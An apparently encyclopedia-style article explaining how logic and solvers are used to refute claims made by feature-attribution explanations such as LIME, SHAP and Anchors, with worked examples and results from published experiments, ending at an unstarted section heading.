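# Formal refutation of claims about feature-attribution explanations of classifiers

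## What a feature attribution says, and how logic can contradict it

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a machine-learning classifier's prediction for one particular input. An attribution method gives each feature of the input (an exam result, a pixel, a blood test) a number, which people read as the feature's importance for the prediction. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A formal refutation states one such reading as an exact claim about the classifier and proves the claim false, usually by producing an input for which it fails. Researchers in automated reasoning began to do this around 2019. Unlike the usual evidence about explanations, such as user studies, a correct counterexample leaves no statistical doubt. However, the exact claim may not be the one that users of the method had in mind, and much of the dispute over these results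 concerns that possibility.

### The classifier as a function

For logical purposes, a classifier is a function κ that maps every point of a feature space to a class. The feature space contains every possible combination of feature values, including combinations nobody has observed. An instance is a point v together with its class κ(v), and an attribution explains one instance.

A logical claim about a classifier depends only on which answer it gives for each input, not on how it computes that answer. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) includes a toy model of university admissions with four yes/no features: work experience, first-time applicant, passed entrance exam and good grades. It is a naive Bayes model, which combines a prior probability of admission with error rates for each feature and admits anyone whose resulting probability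 is at least 0.5. An applicant with all four features gets a probability of 0.9971 and is admitted. The model's decisions fit in a table of 16 rows, one for each combination of features, each ending in "admit" or "reject". Anyone can check a logical claim about the model against this table without knowing Bayes' rule.

Real models have too many features for a table, since each yes/no feature doubles the table's length. Researchers instead give a description of the model to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist.

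### What the methods return

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which learns a simple model that imitates the classifier near one input, v. LIME samples inputs near v, records the classifier's prediction on each, and fits a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the results. These coefficients are the attribution. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes the convention that features with large coefficients count as important for the prediction.

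Anchors, a later method by the same three researchers, also works by sampling, but instead of numbers it returns a rule of the form "if these features have these values, then the class is X."

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. This value is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players.

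Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, applies to neural networks. The user picks a baseline input x′, and the method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, adding up the network's sensitivity to each feature along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

If f is differentiable everywhere, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes. So each feature's score is its share of the difference between the two outputs. Because f is a real-valued output of the network, not the class itself, a claim about the class needs one more step.

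LIME and SHAP scores can also be turned into rules. The reader takes the features with the largest scores and uses their values in v as the condition of an if-then rule. The scores don't determine how many features to include, so someone has to choose. When Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) compared LIME with a solver in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, they had to give LIME a target size, and they used the size of an explanation the solver had already found.

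### Three readings, written out

A list of scores such as (0.4, −0.1, 0.0) is neither true nor false until someone interprets it as a claim, and logic can contradict only that interpretation.

**These features are enough.** For a set S of features, this reading becomes:

for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

For the applicant with all four features in the admissions model, the claim "work experience and good grades are enough" is true, because all four rows of the table that have both end in "admit". The claim "work experience and the entrance exam are enough" is false, because an applicant who has those two but has applied before and has poor grades gets a probability of 0.1218 and is rejected.

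**This feature does not matter.** People tend to read a score of zero this way. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, gives the common understanding of SHAP scores: a positive or negative score indicates that the feature can contribute to changing the prediction, and a score of 0 indicates no contribution. There are at least two ways to make this exact. The strong version concerns the whole classifier:

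for all x and x′ that differ only in feature i: κ(x) = κ(x′)

The weak version concerns only the instance at hand:

for every set S of features: if S is enough, then S without i is also enough

A feature that passes the strong test passes the weak one at every instance. Passing the weak test at one instance doesn't guarantee passing the strong test, because a feature can be dispensable for one prediction and still change the class elsewhere in feature space. Most work on formal refutation uses the weak test.

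**This feature matters more than that one.** Logic has no ready-made scale of importance, so it cannot translate this reading in full. It can set a minimum, though. Whatever "matters more" means, feature i should not matter more than feature j if i does not matter at all and j does:

if |score of i| > |score of j|, then it is not the case that i is irrelevant and j is relevant

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use violations of this condition as one of their tests. Reading an attribution as a ranking arguably deserves the most attention. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, argues that the order of the features is what matters to a human decision maker, even when the numbers are inaccurate.

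### Why one input is sometimes proof

"These features are enough" is a claim about all inputs, so a single input can refute it, but confirming it requires an argument that covers the entire feature space, or at least the inputs that agree with v on S. The reverse is true of claims that something exists. One input can confirm "A change to these features can flip the prediction", but refuting it requires ruling out every combination of new values.

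Solvers are useful here because S is sufficient exactly when no x agrees with v on S and gets a different class. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) sets up the check as a search for such an x. The solver either finds one, which is a counterexample, or proves that none exists, which proves that S is sufficient.

The other readings are harder to refute. Refuting the weak version of "feature i does not matter" requires proving that some set S is enough, which is a fact about many inputs, and then finding one input that shows S without i is not enough. Refuting a ranking also requires proving that the higher-ranked feature is irrelevant, which a single input cannot show.

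A single counterexample refutes a claim that a rule holds for all inputs, but not a claim that it holds for at least 95% of them. Refuting the second claim requires counting the inputs where the rule fails and showing that they make up more than 5% of the total.

### An explanation, a reading rule, a method

The narrowest claim that logic can refute is a single explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to get a score for each class, on a well-known dataset of zoo animals. In their simplest illustration, the model has one tree per class, and each tree tests one feature. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this with the rule that an animal with no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins is a reptile. The dataset also contains a toad, which has none of the four either, but the model classifies it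 as an amphibian. Having no tail gives "amphibian" a score of 0.0079, while having no venom gives "reptile" a score of −0.0445, and every other class also scores below zero. The toad refutes this rule for this model, but it doesn't show how well Anchors explains the model's classifications of other animals.

A rule for reading scores, such as "a feature with score zero does not matter", applies to all classifiers and all instances, so a counterexample consists of a classifier, an instance and the correctly computed scores. The classifier may be tiny and artificial. Such a counterexample shows that the rule is not valid in general, but it does not show how often the rule fails on models that people use.

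Some claims are about an attribution method as a whole. The original case for Integrated Gradients included the claim that it is the only method satisfying certain desirable axioms, which can be refuted by finding another method that satisfies them too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that two groups found such counterexamples. It then gives four other sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients within a class of attribution methods. The counterexamples removed one justification for the method and the new axiom sets supply others, but the scores it assigns are unchanged.

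*Disproving XAI Myths* presents the claim that Shapley values are adequate for explanation as a myth that formal methods have disproved. The proofs concern particular ways of reading the scores, and extending them to the whole approach assumes that these are the readings that matter.

### Sufficient sets and changing sets

The readings above lean on the words "enough", "relevant" and "irrelevant", which have exact definitions in this literature.

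A **sufficient set** for an instance is a set of features whose values in that instance force the prediction, whatever values the other features take. (The papers call it a weak abductive explanation.) A **minimal sufficient set** is one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Shih and colleagues introduced these minimal sets in 2018 as prime-implicant explanations, for Bayesian network classifiers that they first compiled into decision diagrams. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same notion from abduction, the search for hypotheses that entail an observation. They extended it to any model that can be written as constraints for a solver, and tried it on neural networks. Most later papers use their name for it, abductive explanation.

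A set of features is a changing set if changing the values of only those features can change the class. A **minimal changing set** (called a contrastive explanation in the papers) is a changing set that contains no smaller one.

A function with four yes/no features, from Huang and Marques-Silva, is small enough to work through by hand:

κ(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ ¬x₄) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄)

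The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". The instance is v = (0, 0, 1, 1). Since x₁ and x₂ are both 0, each of the three brackets is false, so κ(v) = 0. We can test whether a set of features is sufficient by substituting the instance's values for those features and examining the function that remains.

| Features fixed | What remains of κ | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3, 4} | x₂ | No: (0, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 |
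| {2, 3} | x₁ ∧ ¬x₄ | No: (1, 0, 1, 0) gives 1 |
| {1, 2} | 0 | Yes |
| {2, 4} | 0 | Yes |

These four checks are enough to find all the minimal sufficient sets. Any subset of an insufficient set is also insufficient, so the first row rules out every set without feature 2, and the second rules out every set that has feature 2 but neither 1 nor 4. Every sufficient set must therefore contain {1, 2} or {2, 4}, which are the two minimal sufficient sets. The first corresponds to the rule "if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, then the class is 0."

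The standard algorithm for finding a minimal sufficient set relies on the same one-way behaviour. It starts with all the features, tries to drop each in turn, and keeps a feature only if the remaining features would not be sufficient without it. With m features, this takes m checks instead of one for every subset. Trying the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 drops 1 and 3 and leaves {2, 4}. The reverse order leaves {1, 2}. Both are correct, so two people can report different minimal sufficient sets for the same prediction without disagreeing.

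The same table gives the minimal changing sets. The counterexample in the first row differs from v only in feature 2, so {2} is one. The counterexample in the second row differs from v in features 1 and 4, and changing either feature alone leaves the class at 0, so {1, 4} is another. There are no others, because any other minimal changing set would have to exclude feature 2 and could not contain both 1 and 4, so it would lie inside {1, 3} or {3, 4}. Freeing {1, 3} leaves {2, 4} fixed, and freeing {3, 4} leaves {1, 2} fixed. Either fixed pair forces the class to stay at 0.

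The collection {1, 2}, {2, 4} and the collection {2}, {1, 4} determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that, in general, the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal changing sets, and vice versa. They derived this from a 1980s result about diagnosing faulty systems, but the idea can be explained directly. If a set S shares no feature with some changing set, the prediction can change while all of S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. If S shares a feature with every changing set, the features outside S contain no changing set, so changing them cannot alter the class, and S is sufficient.

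One formula displays both collections at once. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, defines the complete reason for a decision as the weakest condition that guarantees it, among those one can build from the instance's own feature values with "and" and "or". For this instance it is:

x₂ = 0 and (x₁ = 0 or x₄ = 1)

The parts joined by "and" are the minimal changing sets. Multiplying the formula out gives alternatives joined by "or", which are the minimal sufficient sets.

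A feature is **relevant** for an instance if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient set, **irrelevant** if it occurs in none, and **necessary** if it occurs in all of them. In the example, features 1, 2 and 4 are relevant, feature 2 is also necessary, and feature 3 is irrelevant. By the duality, a feature occurs in some minimal sufficient set exactly when it occurs in some minimal changing set, so relevance can be defined with either kind of set. Huang and Marques-Silva mistakenly add that the definition of "necessary" could also use changing sets. Feature 2 is necessary but does not occur in the minimal changing set {1, 4}. A necessary feature instead forms a changing set by itself, as {2} does here.

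Irrelevance is the weak version of "does not matter", because a feature can be irrelevant at one point and still affect the prediction at another. At (0, 0, 1, 1), feature 3 is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it. But at (1, 0, 1, 0), switching feature 3 from 1 to 0 changes the function's value from 1 to 0.

### The Shapley formula

Shapley values require a game, meaning a set of players and a value function that assigns a worth to every group of players. In explanation the players are the features. The usual value function assigns to a set S the expected output of the classifier with the features in S fixed:

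φ(S) = average of κ(x) over all x with xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S

This treats the classes as numbers, here 0 and 1. Huang and Marques-Silva give every point of feature space equal weight in the average; other assumptions about how inputs are distributed lead to other averages and so to other scores. With F for the set of all m features, the exact SHAP score of feature i is:

Sv(i) = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S) ]

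If we fix the features one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that the features fixed before i are exactly those in S. The score is therefore the average change in expected output when we fix feature i.

In the four-feature example, 6 of the 16 points have output 1, so φ(∅) = 6/16. Fixing feature 2 at 0 leaves eight points, one of which has output 1, so φ({2}) = 1/8. Fixing feature 1 as well brings the average to 0. For an instance with prediction 0, a set is sufficient exactly when its φ is 0, so the value function determines which sets are sufficient. But the formula also counts changes in φ between two insufficient sets. For example, fixing feature 3 alone raises the average from 6/16 to 8/16. Such changes do not cancel out in the averaging, so feature 3 has an exact score of 1/12 even though it is irrelevant.

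Whether that is a defect depends on what the scores are for. The argument for Shapley values is axiomatic. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one solution in their class of additive importance measures has a certain set of desirable properties. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that nobody has proved that these axioms capture any property of a good explanation. People also read more into the scores than the axioms guarantee. Under one axiom, a feature with no influence gets a score of zero. Someone who discards a feature because its score is zero is relying on the converse, which does not follow from the axiom.

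All of this concerns the exact score. The formula sums over 2^(m−1) sets and needs an average for each. Exact computation is intractable for most kinds of model, so the SHAP tool, the software package people use, estimates the scores instead. *Disproving XAI Myths* reports that the tool never really replicated the exact values. A theorem about exact scores therefore undermines the theory behind the tool, but it can't be used to predict the tool's output for a given model. A misleading output may come from the formula or from the estimation, and finding out which requires computing the exact score as well.

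## Testing whether the features listed by Anchors and LIME are enough

### Seven trees, a pit viper and a toad

The zoo model that Ignatiev and colleagues used for their counterexample is small enough to check completely by hand. The table lists its seven trees and their scores for the pit viper and the toad. The model predicts the class with the highest score, shown in bold.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper | Toad |
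|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | **0.0079** |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | **0.0290** | −0.0445 |

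The table shows why Anchors' rule for the pit viper (no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins) fails. No tree tests for hair or teeth, so those two conditions don't affect the prediction. The conditions on milk and fins keep the mammal and fish scores low, but the rule doesn't restrict feathers, legs, backbone or tail, and any of these can give another class the highest score. As printed in the paper, the rule also fits ordinary birds, which have no hair, milk, teeth or fins, and whose feathers give "bird" a score of 0.2853.

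A correct rule is longer: if an animal has a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs, the model classifies it as a reptile. Under these six conditions, every other class scores at most −0.0537, while reptile scores at least −0.0445. Reptile therefore wins whether or not the animal is venomous, even though venom is the only feature the reptile tree tests. The model classifies the pit viper as a reptile mostly because every other class scores so low. The rule is also correct with venom in place of the tail. If the animal is venomous, reptile scores 0.0290, which beats the best possible amphibian score of 0.0079. These two six-feature sets are the only minimal sufficient sets for the pit viper.

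### How a solver checks a rule

Nobody can do this by eye for a model with fifty trees per class. Ignatiev and colleagues built a tool, XPlainer, that turns the check into a single question for a solver:

1. Write the model as constraints. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf becomes an if-then statement. For the amphibian tree these are "if tail, then r₁ = −0.0547" and "if no tail, then r₁ = 0.0079", where r₁ is the tree's contribution. The score of a class is the sum of the contributions of its trees.
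2. Add the rule under test: no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins.
3. Add the statement that some class other than reptile scores at least as high as reptile.
4. Ask the solver for values that satisfy all of this at once.

Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the rule is sufficient. The pit viper rule has many counterexamples. The toad is one, and a feathered animal with six legs is another, because the constraints don't exclude it.

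Real datasets also have features that are not yes/no. For a feature with several categories, XPlainer uses one yes/no variable per category and requires exactly one of them to be true. For a numeric feature, it uses one yes/no variable, such as "age below 37", for each threshold in the trees, because two ages on the same side of every threshold have the same effect on the model's output. The solver has to combine this logic with sums of real numbers, so Ignatiev and colleagues used Z3, an SMT solver, which handles both.

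These tests require access to the trees and their leaf values. LIME and Anchors need only the model's outputs, so they also work on models that nobody can translate into constraints.

### Repairing and shortening a rule

XPlainer can turn an insufficient rule into a sufficient one by repeating the same check. It runs the deletion procedure from the previous section, trying to drop the features that Anchors left out before the ones that Anchors listed. This order keeps the result close to the original rule.

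For the pit viper, the procedure cannot drop feathers, legs or backbone, because the model could predict another class if any of them were free to vary. It can drop venom while the tail is fixed, but then it must keep the tail. Of Anchors' four features, it drops hair and teeth, which the model does not use, and keeps milk and fins. The result is the six-feature rule above.

If a rule passes the check, XPlainer runs the same deletion on the rule to check for unnecessary conditions. In the zoo model, an explanation of why a bear is a mammal can shrink to the one condition "gives milk", because the mammal score of 0.3615 is higher than any score another class can reach.

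The procedure is not guaranteed to find either the smallest sufficient set or the repair closest to the original rule. Finding the smallest set is harder and can take exponentially many solver calls.

### The results on five datasets

For the main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees with the widely used program XGBoost, using 50 trees per class and up to three questions on each path. The creators of Anchors had shown its advantage over LIME on three of the five datasets, which cover whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year (adult), whether a loan will go bad (lending) and whether a released prisoner will reoffend (recidivism). The other two cover reoffending by criminal defendants (compas) and credit risk (german). The team used both tools to explain the model's prediction for every distinct row of each dataset, and checked every explanation.

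| Dataset (features) | Rows | Anchors' rule not enough | LIME's features not enough | Mean size, Anchors | Mean size after repair or reduction | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (12) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| lending (9) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| recidivism (15) | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.11 |
| compas (11) | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.06 |
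| german (21) | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 1.33 |

On four of the five datasets, most explanations from both tools left out at least one feature the prediction depended on. Anchors may have done so badly on the german data because its rules were too short. They had 2.2 features on average, while every repaired or reduced set for that dataset had at least three.

LIME failed less often than Anchors on four datasets, but it had an advantage because the team had set it to return as many features as an explanation found by the solver. LIME still usually picked the wrong features. On the german data, it returned a sufficient set with no superfluous features for 0.1% of applicants.

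Lending is the exception, probably because the prediction often depends on only one or two features, so a short rule can easily be sufficient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explained a different boosted-tree model of the same data and found that a very low credit score was enough by itself to predict a bad loan.

Checking was fast, at least at this scale. Repairing a rule took under half a second on average for every dataset except german, where it took about 8 seconds. Computing a smallest sufficient set for the german data took about a minute.

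These results date from 2019, and later tests on other kinds of model have mostly given similar results, though the tools have done well in some respects. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) applied an easier test than sufficiency. It identified the features that occur most often across all the minimal sufficient sets for an instance, and counted how many of them Anchors and SHAP had picked. Both tools usually did well, but in more than 2,000 instances Anchors' rule included none of the most common features. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) tested Anchors on decision trees and found that its rules often contained features that the tree never tests on the instance's path, much like hair and teeth in the zoo example.

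### What Anchors promises

An obvious objection is that Anchors never promised certainty. The wording of the 2018 paper is partly to blame for the confusion. It describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". Marques-Silva takes this at face value and argues that anyone should then be able to verify an anchor as a sufficient set. But Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin go on to say that the prediction is "(almost) always the same", and their formal definition is probabilistic. For a rule A that the instance v satisfies, it is:

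prec(A) = probability that κ(z) = κ(v), for z drawn from D among inputs that satisfy A

A is an anchor if prec(A) ≥ τ

Here D is a distribution of inputs around the instance, and the threshold τ is 0.95 in their experiments. Since Anchors can only estimate the precision by sampling, the actual guarantee has a second layer of probability:

Pr( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

They set δ to 0.05, so the guarantee is roughly that, with 95% confidence, the rule holds for at least 95% of the inputs drawn from D. For tabular data, Anchors draws those inputs by taking whole rows from a dataset and overwriting the features that the rule mentions. An earlier version of the method, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), uses the same approach and includes the qualification "with high probability" in its description of an anchor.

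The high failure rates are unsurprising given this definition. Anchors starts from an empty rule and adds conditions, and among the rules that reach the threshold it selects the one that applies to the most inputs. Adding a condition can only reduce that number, so once a rule reaches 95%, adding the features that would remove its remaining exceptions can't make it more likely to be selected. XPlainer, however, rejects a rule if there is a single exception anywhere in feature space.

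Ribeiro and colleagues also measured the rules' precision on rows that neither the model nor Anchors had seen. For boosted trees, it averaged 96.2% on adult, 94.8% on recidivism and 99.3% on lending. Their models had 400 trees, so they weren't the same classifiers that XPlainer checked. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, though, because a rule can be right about 96% of the people in a census file and still have a counterexample.

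"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" acknowledges that anchors can have exceptions. It lists as a limitation that two anchors with different predictions may apply to the same input. Two truly sufficient sets could never conflict in this way, because the input would need to have both classes.

How much the refutation matters therefore depends on how someone uses the rule. A bank that tells an applicant "anyone with these two characteristics gets this decision" is making the claim that XPlainer refutes. An analyst who wants to anticipate the model's behaviour on similar customers may be content with a rule that holds 95% of the time. In a study with 26 students, participants who had seen one anchor for an income prediction correctly predicted the model's output on every new case where they felt confident. After they saw a second anchor, 87.4% of their confident predictions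 were correct.

### Counting the exceptions

Logic can also test a promise of 95%, by counting exceptions. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, presented such a test at the SAT conference in 2019. In logic, a "model" of a formula is an assignment that makes it true, and model counting means finding how many there are. With the classifier and the rule written as one formula, the precision is a ratio of two counts:

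precision = (inputs that satisfy A and get the class κ(v)) / (inputs that satisfy A)

The pit viper rule, for example, leaves five of the model's seven questions open: tail, feathers, six legs, backbone and venom. If we treat these as independent yes/no questions, there are 32 combinations. The model predicts reptile only when the animal has no feathers, does not have six legs, has a backbone, and has a tail or venom or both. Three combinations meet these conditions, so the rule's precision is 3/32, or about 9%.

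Narodytska and colleagues applied the idea to binarized neural networks, which are fairly easy to translate into logic because their weights and internal signals are only −1 or 1. They trained one network on each of the adult, recidivism and lending datasets and computed anchors for 300 randomly chosen inputs per dataset. Even these small networks produced formulas with 80,000 to 290,000 clauses, too large for exact counting, so they used the approximate counter ApproxMC3.

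Anchors reported an average precision of over 0.99 on all three datasets. The counted precision was lower by 0.34 on adult, 0.25 on recidivism and 0.13 on lending. On adult, the rules therefore held, on average, for only about two thirds of the inputs that fit them.

The counter's formal guarantee is too loose to establish gaps of this size on its own. At the settings used, each count has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. The team relied instead on the counter's accuracy in practice, where errors are typically around 4%. Certified counting, discussed in the section on how far to trust the checker, would provide firmer evidence.

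A more serious problem is that the two precisions are averages over different inputs. The count weights every combination of feature values equally, while Anchors draws its inputs from rows of real data. Narodytska and colleagues present their ratio as exactly the precision in the definition of an anchor, but that is true only if the distribution D is uniform. If a rule held for 99% of realistic inputs and 65% of all inputs, both numbers would be correct. The gaps therefore show that Anchors' precision doesn't carry over to the whole feature space, but not that Anchors misestimated precision on the distribution it samples from.

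The team also ran a version closer to the idea of a local explanation, counting only inputs that differ from the instance in at most half of the features the rule leaves open. This version still gave every counted input equal weight. The gaps shrank to 0.20 on adult, 0.21 on recidivism and 0.08 on lending.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* addresses the difference in weighting more directly by comparing Anchors with a logic-based method on decision trees, under both a uniform distribution and one based on the data. It reports that Anchors failed to give rules that were both precise and short under either distribution. However, the logic-based method ran with a range of precision thresholds while Anchors followed its own measure, so the two methods did not have exactly the same objective.

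### Sets that are enough most of the time

If 95% is acceptable, a solver can also search for feature sets that meet that threshold. A **probabilistic sufficient set** is a set S of features for which the prediction stays the same for at least a fraction T of the inputs that agree with the instance on S. When T = 1, this is ordinary sufficiency. Anchors are defined similarly, but for probabilistic sufficient sets researchers usually count all inputs equally and compute the fraction with a guarantee.

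*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) illustrates the definition with a decision tree on three features. For the instance it considers, only the full set {1, 2, 3} guarantees the prediction. Fixing feature 3 alone preserves the prediction for 14 of 20 inputs, which meets the threshold T = 0.7. Fixing features 1 and 2 together preserves it for 3/4 of inputs, which also meets the threshold, although neither feature does so by itself.

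Under the relaxed definition, adding a feature to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. This never happens with ordinary sufficient sets, which is why testing features one at a time works for them. The four-feature function from the previous section assigns class 0 to the instance (0, 0, 1, 1) and to 10 of the 16 points overall, so the empty set preserves the prediction with probability 0.625. Fixing feature 3 lowers that probability to 0.5, so with T = 0.6 the empty set is a probabilistic sufficient set but {3} is not.

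As a result, even if removing any single feature from a set makes it fail, the set may still contain a smaller one that passes. Only checking all its subsets would rule this out. Izza and colleagues settle for sets that meet the single-feature condition, which they call locally minimal. They cite earlier results on decision trees in which 99.8% of such sets were truly minimal.

To check whether a set reaches the threshold, they either use approximate model counting or draw random inputs. For random inputs, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives the number needed:

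N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With N samples, the estimate is within ε of the true fraction with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, N is 738, regardless of the number of features. Sampling is much faster than counting. But counting bounds the error as a proportion of the true value instead of by a fixed margin, and Izza and colleagues preferred it for thresholds as high as 0.99.

The sets can be much shorter at T = 0.95. For random forests, which classify by a vote of many decision trees, ordinary minimal sufficient sets on the german data had 12.3 features on average, compared with 3.2 at T = 0.95. The average fell from 5.6 to 3.2 on adult and from 21.5 to 2.9 on ionosphere, which has 34 features. The reduction depends on the function, though. On an artificial dataset based on parity, where nearly every relevant feature can flip the answer, the average only fell from 6.8 to 6.4.

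The figures for the german dataset help explain the 99.7% failure rate in the 2019 experiment, even though they come from a different type of model. On that dataset, most of the features in a fully sufficient set are needed only to cover the last 5% of inputs. A method that stops at 95% will return short rules, and almost all of them will have exceptions.

### Counterexamples that could not exist

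The other common objection is that the counterexamples may be impossible. XPlainer searches every combination of feature values, including ones that no real person could have, such as being married with a marital status of "never married". Few users would care if a rule failed only for such inputs. The objection does not apply to the toad, which is a real animal from the dataset, but the published failure rates do not distinguish realistic counterexamples from impossible ones, such as a feathered animal with six legs.

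Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, addressed this by adding background knowledge to the constraints. With φ standing for that knowledge, a set S is sufficient if:

for all x that satisfy φ: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

The solver can now return only counterexamples that are consistent with φ. Any set that was sufficient before remains sufficient, and some shorter sets become sufficient.

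Yu and colleagues automatically extracted the knowledge from the training data. Their program takes each feature in turn, treats it as the class to predict, and looks for short if-then rules that hold for every row, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". On average it found nearly 2,000 rules per dataset.

One of their examples is a model that predicts income with three rules, applied in order. If a person is married, it predicts at least $50,000. Otherwise, if the person is a man who is not a husband, it predicts less. For everyone else, it predicts at least $50,000. The model predicts the lower income for a separated man listed as "not in family", and the minimal sufficient set consists of his marital status, relationship and sex. Relationship and sex alone are not enough, because the model would predict the higher income for a married man listed as "not in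 family". If the background knowledge includes the rule that every man who is "not in family" is separated, that counterexample is excluded, and relationship and sex are enough.

That rule holds in Yu and colleagues' illustrative six-row table, where only one man is "not in family". It is false of men in general, many of whom are divorced or have never married. A combination can be missing from the data because it is impossible or because nobody recorded it, and the program cannot distinguish the two cases. Yu and colleagues suggest discarding rules that do poorly on new data. They also give a procedure that lists the rules used in an explanation, so that a person can reject the bad ones.

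They then repeated the test of heuristic explanations on a larger scale and added SHAP. They used 62 versions of 24 datasets and three types of model: decision lists (ordered if-then rules like the income example), boosted trees and binarized neural networks. For both LIME and SHAP, they took all the features whose scores had the sign that supports the prediction, instead of a fixed number of features. The table gives the average percentage of explanations that were correct, first without background knowledge and then with it.

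| Tool | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1 | 38.3 → 60.6 | 8.2 → 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7 | 72.9 → 93.8 | 58.9 → 95.0 |
| Anchors | 24.0 → 73.9 | 13.9 → 73.0 | 6.6 → 70.1 |

About 86% of Anchors' rules for boosted trees fail without background knowledge, in line with the 2019 results, but only 27% fail with it. So a large majority of the failures depended on combinations of values that conflict with patterns in the data, which clearly supports the objection. But even with background knowledge, more than a quarter of Anchors' rules fail on each type of model, and LIME's explanations are wrong more often than right on two of the three.

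The figures without background knowledge are a lower limit on correctness, because an explanation with no counterexample among all inputs has none among the possible ones. The figures with background knowledge could be too low or too high. The extracted rules may miss some impossible combinations, which makes the test too strict, or exclude real people, which makes it too lenient. Each rule was more than 99% accurate on unseen rows, on average, but with nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, even rare exceptions could add up.

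Marques-Silva accepts that some inputs may be impossible and that the later results are less negative on average, but he still doubts that explanations without guarantees will help people to trust AI. The results support him if explanations of this kind should always be right. They give less support to his broader claim that such tools' feature sets are insufficient in the vast majority of cases, which is true of Anchors only if every combination of values counts as a possible input.

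SHAP's high scores also need careful interpretation, because taking every feature with a supporting score can produce a long list. Longer lists are more likely to be sufficient, and a list of all the features would always be sufficient. When Yu and colleagues ran the deletion procedure on the correct explanations from all three tools, they found that most contained superfluous features, often many. They also found that background knowledge increased the number of superfluous features, because fewer features were then needed.

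Background knowledge makes minimal changing sets larger. For boosted trees on the adult data, it increased the average size of the smallest changing set from 1.1 features to 2.1, while reducing that of the smallest sufficient set from 5.0 to 2.8. Without the constraints, changing one feature was usually enough to flip the prediction, but often only by creating a person who contradicts the data. Keeping the person consistent typically required changing a second feature too. For example, if a man's marital status becomes "married", his relationship has to become "husband".

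## Exact Shapley values that mislead about a single prediction

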